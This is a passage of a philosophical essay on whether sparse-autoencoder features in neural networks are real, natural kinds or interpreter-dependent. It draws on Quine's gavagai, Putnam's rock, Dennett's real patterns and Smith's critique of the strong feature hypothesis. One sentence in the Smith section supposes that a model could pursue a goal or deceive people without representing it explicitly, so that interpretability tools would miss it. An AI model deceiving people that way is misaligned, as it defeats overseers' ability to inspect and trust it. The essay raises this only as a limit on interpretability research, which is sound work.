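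The main objection is that this test may admit almost anything. S-words other than "short" do have something in common, and someone might want a list of them. The circle of activations is a harder case. Each of the six directions in the first dictionary picks out points that are close together, and so does each direction in the rotated copy. If real similarity is enough, every rotation gives six more kinds, and there are infinitely many rotations. Dupré can reply that most of these groupings serve no serious inquiry. But then he is relying mostly on our interests to shorten the list, and the theory can't tell us when a list is complete.

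### Pluralism about decomposition

Williams and colleagues apply a related view to interpretability. They criticise the assumption, which they call the One True Decomposition, that a model divides into parts in a single natural way regardless of what we want to explain. They argue that researchers often see feature splitting as a problem because they assume there is a "ground truth" decomposition still to be found.

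Williams and colleagues draw their alternative from work on mechanisms in biology. A neuroscientist can treat the firing of a neuron as one step in a larger process, or explain the firing by the opening and closing of channels in the cell's membrane. Both descriptions identify mechanisms, and the smaller one isn't more real. Williams and colleagues recommend explanatory pluralism, the view that understanding a system often takes several models suited to different aims. They would judge a decomposition by how well it helps us understand causes, predict behaviour and intervene.

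This is a good reason not to treat every difference between dictionaries as an error. But the comparison with neurons and channels fits feature splitting only loosely. The channels are parts of the neuron and work together to make it fire. The text latent covers a narrower class of inputs than the general latent, as "labrador" is narrower than "dog", but it isn't part of the general latent in the way a channel is part of a neuron. Evidence that mechanisms contain smaller mechanisms therefore doesn't by itself show that general and specific features are equally real.

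A difference in level also can't explain why two SAEs of the same size learn different dictionaries when only the random seed changes, because neither dictionary describes the network at a finer level than the other. A pluralist could still accept both if they served different aims, but researchers don't choose a seed with an aim in mind.

A pluralist can also reject a decomposition. If a latent labelled "starts with S" does not activate on "short", predictions based on that label are false at their own level of description. This would count against the inventory under Williams and colleagues' criteria, which require predictions and interventions to succeed.

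### Convention

Conventionalists, at the opposite extreme from essentialists, hold that nature has no kinds and that people create them by classifying. Daly (1998), in *Natural kinds*, attributes to Locke and the philosopher Bas van Fraassen a suspicion that the idea of necessity in nature is obscure and that necessity comes only from human convention. On this view, gold must have atomic number 79 because chemists have decided to use the word that way. Neither base64 latent would be a natural kind, and researchers could list whichever they find convenient.

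A difficulty for conventionalism is that conventions don't guarantee successful predictions. Researchers can choose whether to list base64 as one entry or three, but the strings that activate the third latent encode ordinary text either way. A conventionalist can accept such regularities and claim only that we decide which of them deserve an entry.

That modest position is close to some forms of realism. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a common view that there are natural ways to classify things, but that kinds are not additional entities. For a network, this would mean that some inventories really divide its activations better than others, although features would not be separate objects in the network.

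Statisticians face a similar problem when they sort data into clusters, because different methods can produce different groups. *What are the true clusters?* (2015) suggests that the idea of a natural kind describes an experience in which "certain categorizations seem impossible to escape". It adds that this experience depends partly on people's personal and social circumstances and can change. A latent that appears with every seed may give researchers the same impression, but an artefact that the training method always produces would do so too.

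Researchers' own views are hard to establish. Culcu classified five machine learning papers by their philosophical assumptions and found that three treated the structures in networks as human constructs, while none treated them as existing independently in nature. But Culcu alone chose and classified the papers, accessibility was one of the selection criteria, and most of the papers were about interpretability in general. Williams and colleagues quote mechanistic interpretability work that explicitly looks for "true" features.

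Researchers may not need to settle the matter for every purpose. *Notes on Quine's Natural Kinds* (1987), by John McCarthy, suggests that AI researchers must solve some philosophical problems and evade others, and puts Quine's problem among those to evade. Researchers building a classifier can follow this advice and keep whatever categories work, but they can't evade the problem if they want to show that an inventory omits nothing important, because that requires a standard for what belongs on the list.

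## Whether features depend on an interpreter

To show that an inventory omits nothing important, researchers need a standard for what belongs in it. Some philosophers, writing about languages, brains and rocks, have argued that no such standard exists for meaning, or even for computation, until an interpreter supplies one. Neural networks are a good test case for these arguments because researchers can read every number inside a network and rerun it with any change they like.

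### Translating "gavagai"

In *Word and Object* (1960), Quine imagined a linguist studying an unfamiliar language whose speakers say "Gavagai" whenever a rabbit runs past. The obvious translation is "rabbit", but the word could also mean "undetached rabbit parts" or "rabbit stage", a brief slice of a rabbit's life. Both are present whenever a rabbit is, so someone who meant either would say "Gavagai" on exactly the same occasions.

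The linguist could point twice and ask whether this gavagai is the same as that one, but must first translate the local expression for "is the same as". If that expression means "belongs to the same rabbit as", the answers will fit rabbit parts just as well. Changes elsewhere can offset a change in the translation of one word, so several complete translations fit everything the speakers say. Quine concluded that translation is indeterminate, meaning that there is no fact, even an undiscoverable one, about which of these translations is right.

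Reconstruction alone doesn't determine an SAE's dictionary either, because a change in the directions can be offset by a change in the strengths. Researchers narrow the choice by assuming sparsity. Quine noticed that linguists make a similar assumption. When they translate a word as "rabbit", they assume that the speakers have a short word for rabbits but not for rabbit stages or parts.

Several philosophers have tried to show that the rival translations don't fit. *Gavagai again* (J. R. G. Williams, 2008) cites counterexamples by Gareth Evans and Jerry Fodor. One way to look for counterexamples is to combine words. If "gavagai" means a rabbit part, speakers should agree to "white gavagai" when they see a brown rabbit with a white tail. A defender of Quine can answer that the word for "white" means "part of a white animal" in this phrase. Each such repair makes the translation more complicated,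 which is a good reason to prefer "rabbit" but doesn't prove the rival translation false.

Language Log's *Gavagai and TZQQA* quotes a 1987 paper in which Quine wrote that a linguist has no choice but to be a behaviourist, since we all learn language by observing what other people say and do. Interpretability researchers can also look inside the network. They could check whether a "gavagai" latent helps it count animals or count feet, which would rule out some labels. Some choices would still remain open, because the six directions on a circle and their rotated copies are equally good even for someone who knows every activation exactly.

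### Three objects or seven

Putnam's argument from conceptual relativity concerns how many objects there are in a world that contains just three individuals, x₁, x₂ and x₃. Most of us would say three. Some Polish logicians held that any two things have a sum, which is also an object, so they would count seven: the three individuals, the three sums of two, and the sum of all three. Putnam thought that neither answer was the right one independently of how we choose to use the word "object".

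A natural reply is that the two sides don't disagree. When the logician says that x₁ + x₂ exists, the rest of us can take this to mean that x₁ and x₂ both exist. In *Sur l'unité de la pensée de Hilary Putnam*, Wagner similarly explains conceptual relativity as the existence of several descriptions that translate into one another and explain the same things. Putnam eventually accepted that this was compatible with one form of metaphysical realism, the view that the world is as it is whatever we say about it.

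We can also choose whether to count sums of features as features. If we do, "blue", "square" and "large" give seven features, and 20 basic features give more than a million. The choice is harmless if the two inventories translate into each other without loss. In the coloured-shapes example, the six separate latents and the nine composites describe the same activations perfectly as long as every input is one coloured shape. But if a researcher edits an activation so that it contains blue and no shape, only the six latents can describe it. Every composite adds as much shape as colour, so no combination of the nine can produce blue alone, even with negative strengths.

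If the network still outputs blue as the colour, this is evidence that it uses colour separately from shape. The evidence isn't conclusive, since edits can activate pathways that real inputs never use. Still, two inventories that are equivalent on the data can lead to different predictions about cases outside it.

### A rock that runs a program

Putnam later argued that even the claim that a system carries out a particular computation has almost no content. In *Representation and Reality* (1988), he offered a proof that every ordinary open physical system implements every finite automaton, an abstract machine with a fixed set of states and a rule for which state follows which. Chalmers goes through the proof and replies to it in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?* (1996).

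Putnam's automaton alternates between two states, A and B, so in seven steps it goes through ABABABA. Take any rock, and watch it from 12:00 to 12:07. Radiation and gravity from its surroundings keep changing it slightly, so it is never in exactly the same total physical state twice. Let s₁ be the collection of physical states it passes through in the first minute, s₂ the collection for the second minute, and so on up to s₇. Then define two broader states:

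- The rock is in state a whenever it is in s₁, s₃, s₅ or s₇.
- The rock is in state b whenever it is in s₂, s₄ or s₆.

Over the seven minutes, the rock goes through the sequence abababa, which matches the automaton step by step. The same method works for any other automaton without inputs. If having a mind only required implementing the right automaton of this kind, the rock would have a mind. Putnam took this to refute the theory that mental states are computational states.

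Searle reached a similar conclusion with a shorter argument in *Is the Brain a Digital Computer?* He argued that some pattern of molecular movement in a large enough wall has the same structure as WordStar, an early word processor, so by the standard definition of computation the wall is running WordStar. Searle conceded that a stricter definition could probably exclude the wall. His deeper objection was that 0s and 1s, unlike mass, aren't physical properties. A voltage is a 1 only because somebody treats it as one. On this view, we assign computations to physical things rather than discover them there.

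### What real implementation requires

Chalmers replies that Putnam's mapping covers only what the rock actually did. A real implementation also has to support counterfactuals, or claims about what would have happened in other circumstances. For example, if the system were in state A for any reason, it would have to move to state B. Had a cloud passed over at 12:03, the rock would have gone through different physical states, and nothing guarantees that these would have matched the automaton. An automaton may also have a rule, such as "C leads to D", that never comes up in a given run, and nothing in Putnam's rock corresponds to it.

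But Chalmers shows that this requirement isn't enough by itself. Suppose the rock contains a reliable clock and a dial that stays wherever someone sets it. The clock's readings can stand for the automaton's successive states, and the dial's settings for its possible starting states. All the counterfactuals are now true, so the rock implements every automaton without inputs.

An automaton with inputs is harder to imitate, because its next state depends on what it receives. But a system can still count as implementing one if it has a dial, records all its inputs and produces the right outputs. Chalmers gives the example of a machine that always outputs zero. If it had a dial and recorded its inputs, it would also count as implementing a machine that tests whether each number is prime and outputs zero either way. Sutter and colleagues' theorem about networks relies on a similar loophole, since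 an activation that differs for every input is in effect a record of the input.

Chalmers therefore turns to automata whose states have parts. Each part must correspond to a separate region of the physical system, and the parts must interact correctly in every combination of values, including combinations that never arise. A system could meet these conditions without implementing the automaton only if each part stored the previous values of all the parts. With three parts, such a system would triple in size at every step and be about 5 × 10⁴⁷ times larger after 100 steps. Chalmers admits that this system is logically possible and shouldn't count as an implementation. He leaves open what further condition would exclude it.

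This also answers part of Searle's argument. Chalmers agrees that most physical systems implement more than one automaton and that our purposes affect which one we discuss. But whether a system implements a particular automaton is objective, just as a table's height and weight don't depend on which one we choose to measure.

A trained network easily meets the requirement for counterfactuals, because its weights determine what it would do with any input. The requirement for separate regions is harder to meet, because features in superposition share neurons and, as in the pentagon, some combinations of them can't be told apart. Chalmers suspects that this requirement is too strict, since a computer with virtual memory can keep moving a value from place to place. But without any such requirement, trivial implementations would count again. One compromise for features would be to require independence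 only for the sparse combinations that occur in real inputs, but then the verdict would depend on the inputs as well as the network.

Bishop (2002), one of Chalmers's critics, defends a weaker version of Putnam's result in *Counterfactuals cannot count*. In this version, the states that any open system goes through over a limited time can be matched to the states an automaton goes through in a particular run. This may matter for theories of consciousness if a system's experience depends only on what actually happens in it. It matters less for a feature inventory, which is supposed to help people predict what a network will do with new text.

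Shagrir argues that existing theories of implementation, including Chalmers's, allow one system to implement several different complex automata at once. Méloux and colleagues found something like this in their XOR networks, where interventions supported two different algorithms. Counterfactual tests can therefore show that an inventory is wrong, but more than one inventory may pass them.

### Betting on a noisy pattern

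If several descriptions can pass, one option is to accept that they all describe something real. Dennett's *Real Patterns* (1991) defends a "mild realism" of this kind about beliefs, and begins with a simpler case. A program prints six pictures, each with ten rows of 90 dots. Every row alternates between ten black dots and ten white dots, starting with black, so the picture shows five black bars. The program also changes some of the dots at random: 1% in the clearest picture, 25% in two others, and 50% in the worst.

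For Dennett, a pattern is real if it makes a shorter description possible, whether or not anyone ever finds that description. For example, sending someone a picture of bars dot by dot takes 900 bits. If the recipient already knows about the bars, the sender only has to identify the dots that don't fit. With 1% noise, the best code needs about 73 bits on average, and with 25% it needs about 730. With 50% it needs the full 900, so knowing about the bars no longer saves anything and the pattern is gone from that picture, even though the same program printed all three.

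Dennett then imagines two people, Jones and Brown, who bet on the next dot. Jones expects plain bars and is wrong about a third of the time. Brown has found some order in what Jones treats as noise and is wrong only 5% of the time, but he has to calculate much more for each bet. Both get rich as long as they allow for their errors when they accept odds. Brown may say that Jones's pattern is a mere appearance, but Jones can reply that if it were, he would have lost his money betting on it.

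Which method is better depends on how much work the calculations take and how much harm the mistakes do. Dennett points out that scientists make the same kind of choice when they use Newton's mechanics instead of Einstein's for everyday engineering. Researchers also make it when they set the sparsity penalty for an SAE. A heavier penalty gives a simpler description with a larger reconstruction error, as Jones's method does. Two dictionaries trained with different penalties could both track something real in the network. What one of them leaves out as error may also be what somebody else needs, as seems to have happened in Google DeepMind's test with harmful requests.

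The comparison doesn't cover every disagreement between dictionaries. Brown's pattern adds detail to Jones's, so we could accept both without contradiction. But a trade-off between simplicity and accuracy doesn't explain why SAEs that differ only in their random seed learn different latents. Dennett allows that there may be no fact about which of two patterns is correct when both beat chance. Like Dupré's pluralism about kinds, this leniency has the drawback of making it easy for a grouping to count as real.

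The philosopher Tyler Millhouse has proposed a stricter test. As Geometry Matters reports it, the more complex the interpretation needed to find a pattern, the less likely the pattern is to be real. The test would count against Putnam's rock, whose states a and b are arbitrary lists, and against the elaborate mappings in Sutter and colleagues' theorem. It wouldn't help choose between two rotated copies of a dictionary, because they are equally simple.

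Dennett's other main example is the Game of Life, a grid of cells that are each on or off. Its only physical law is that, at each step, a cell will be on if exactly three of its neighbours were on, unchanged if exactly two were, and off otherwise. Yet one arrangement of five cells, called a glider, moves diagonally across the grid, and people who know about gliders can predict what will happen without calculating each cell. An arrangement of about 10¹³ cells could run a chess program, and the easiest way to predict it would be to look for good chess moves.

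Researchers similarly know the rule for every number in a network but still need higher-level patterns to understand what it does. Gliders and chess aren't in the rule for the cells, and a pattern in a network's behaviour may likewise be real even if no single component represents it.

### Smith's case against the strong feature hypothesis

Lewis Smith's 2024 essay draws heavily on Dennett to argue against the strong feature hypothesis, the idea that a long enough list of understandable directions would completely describe a model.

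Smith objects that we have no clear test for whether a concept is simple enough to be a basic entry. "Dog" seems simple, but it could be a compound of all the breeds. If "greyhound" is simple too, we need a way to decide whether a network should give it a separate direction or treat it as a variation on "dog". Making the catalogue longer doesn't help, and Smith compares doing so to what Funes does in a story by Jorge Luis Borges. Funes has a perfect memory and gives each number its own name, such as "the Whale", but can't understand why this is the opposite of a number system.

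Smith also applies Ludwig Wittgenstein's idea that the meaning of a word is its use. Smith studied how small Pythia models handle relative clauses, as in "the keys that the man lost are here". Some latents seemed to track whether a noun was singular or plural. The texts that most strongly activated these latents suggested a narrower meaning, so a label based on those texts would not have described the latents' role in these sentences. If a latent's role changes with the context, it may have no single correct label. That is a problem for the usual way of labelling latents, but it doesn't make their meaning depend on an observer, because researchers can test what a latent does in each context.

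A more serious problem for any complete inventory is tacit representation, an idea Smith takes from an earlier essay by Dennett. A system represents something tacitly when it behaves as if it had the information but doesn't store it as a separate item. The chess program AlphaZero combines a neural network with a search through possible moves. If it prefers one move to another because a search 200 moves deep led to better positions, the program may not store that reason anywhere. A bacterium also behaves in ways that help it reproduce without containing any representation of that goal.

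Smith doesn't expect to find a literal search of this kind in a language model's weights. The example only has to show that a system can behave competently without explicitly representing what its behaviour achieves. If a model could pursue a goal or deceive people in this way, even a perfect list of its features might omit the goal or the deception.

Explaining a model's abilities by its features can also lead to a regress. If someone says that a model recognises Arabic because it has an Arabic feature, we still need to know how the feature recognises Arabic. It might detect only the letters of the alphabet, or it might respond to grammar as well, and these would take very different computations. If each feature recognised its concept by means of another feature that recognised the same concept, the explanation would never end. It can end if features depend on simpler and simpler ones, down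 to operations that require no understanding, such as checking a token against a list. Those operations would then explain how the model recognises Arabic, and the label "Arabic" would only describe what they achieve.

In a later review of the essay, Smith thought it should have been a bit more confident and that "the strong feature hypothesis is wrong" would have been a better title. Smith now believes the regress was probably always fatal to any version of the hypothesis in which every feature has one meaning that people can understand. A version with basic directions but no requirement on what they mean is easier to defend, though Smith is sceptical of that too. According to Smith, the strong hypothesis was once extremely widespread among interpretability researchers but is much less so now.

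These arguments give more reason to doubt that a concept inventory could be complete than that it could be unique. The variables a network represents explicitly could still form a determinate set, even if much of what the network can do depends on something else. Smith also accepts that networks represent many interesting things as directions, and values SAEs as a tool for exploring them.

### Would success be a miracle?

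The main argument for realism about features comes from the philosophy of science. Putnam (1976) observed that if electrons and DNA exist, the partial truth of theories about them naturally explains why those theories succeed. If they don't exist, the success is hard to explain. Philosophers call this the no-miracles argument, after Putnam's remark that realism is the only philosophy that doesn't make the success of science a miracle.

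Ayonrinde and Jaburi first apply the argument to the network itself, which they compare to a scientific theory because it makes accurate predictions about new data. They think this would be miraculous if the network's internal states didn't correspond, at least roughly, to real structure in the world. They then apply the argument to a researcher's explanation of the network. They think it would be a remarkable coincidence for an explanation to accurately predict the activations at every layer, and the effects of intervening on them, without roughly matching the network's own computation. They conclude that "we ought to be realists about features, as variables of computation", and that the network's own explanation is unique.

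One test for whether a state is a representation, adapted from the philosopher Jacqueline Harding, doesn't mention an interpreter. A state represents a property if it carries information about the property, the network uses that information, and the state can misrepresent. To check the last condition for a state thought to represent Arabic, a researcher could copy it into the activation for an English text. The network should then be more likely to treat the text as Arabic.

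Ayonrinde and Jaburi conclude more from the network's success than it supports. Accurate predictions are good evidence that training has captured some structure in the data, but every candidate dictionary describes the same network, so its success doesn't favour one dictionary over another. The network could also have captured that structure tacitly, without representing it. Dennett remarks that the design of a bird's wing reflects the principles of aerodynamics without representing them. The wing's success in flight is strong evidence that it is well shaped, but not that it represents individual aerodynamic variables.

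The argument from a researcher's success is stronger, but few explanations are successful enough for it to apply. Ayonrinde and Jaburi suggest that an account of how a small network does modular arithmetic might qualify, but they acknowledge that other explanations noticeably change a model's performance when researchers substitute them for part of its computation. The experiment with GPT-4 showed that SAEs have this problem on a large scale.

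How strongly a success supports an explanation also depends on how often false explanations succeed. Suppose that one candidate explanation in 100 is true, that true ones always pass a test, and that false ones pass 5% of the time. Among 10,000 candidates, 100 true ones and 495 false ones will pass, so an explanation that passes has only about a one in six chance of being true. Ignoring the rarity of true explanations is the base-rate fallacy, and critics have said that the no-miracles argument relies on it. Ayonrinde and Jaburi cite a version by the philosophers Richard Dawid and Stephan Hartmann that avoids the fallacy by accounting for how often theories in a field succeed.

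Comparisons with random networks give some idea of how easily an explanation can pass a test without describing anything the network has learned. Automatic labels score about as well on large random networks as on trained ones, so a good score is weak evidence that a label describes something learned. Sutter and colleagues' linear mappings are better evidence because their success depended on training.

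Even if an inventory's success couldn't be a coincidence, a different inventory might succeed just as well. If a network used a circle, the six directions and their rotated copies would predict its activations equally well, because the circle is real. The no-miracles argument therefore supports realism only about what the successful descriptions have in common.

Putnam also argued that although Einstein's theory replaced Newton's, a realist can say that both describe the same gravitational field and that Einstein described it better. A realist about features would likewise expect better dictionaries to keep and correct the entries of earlier ones. The directions that persisted in Peng and colleagues' larger dictionaries give some support to realism about those entries, but many others didn't persist.

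Ayonrinde and Jaburi accept that researchers have to make choices. They say that the best explanation of a network depends on the concepts people already have and on what they want to do with it. They also point out that anyone who trains an SAE is already assuming that features are sparse and linear. They are realists about the computation inside the network, but they accept that people with different purposes may be right to describe it at different levels of detail.
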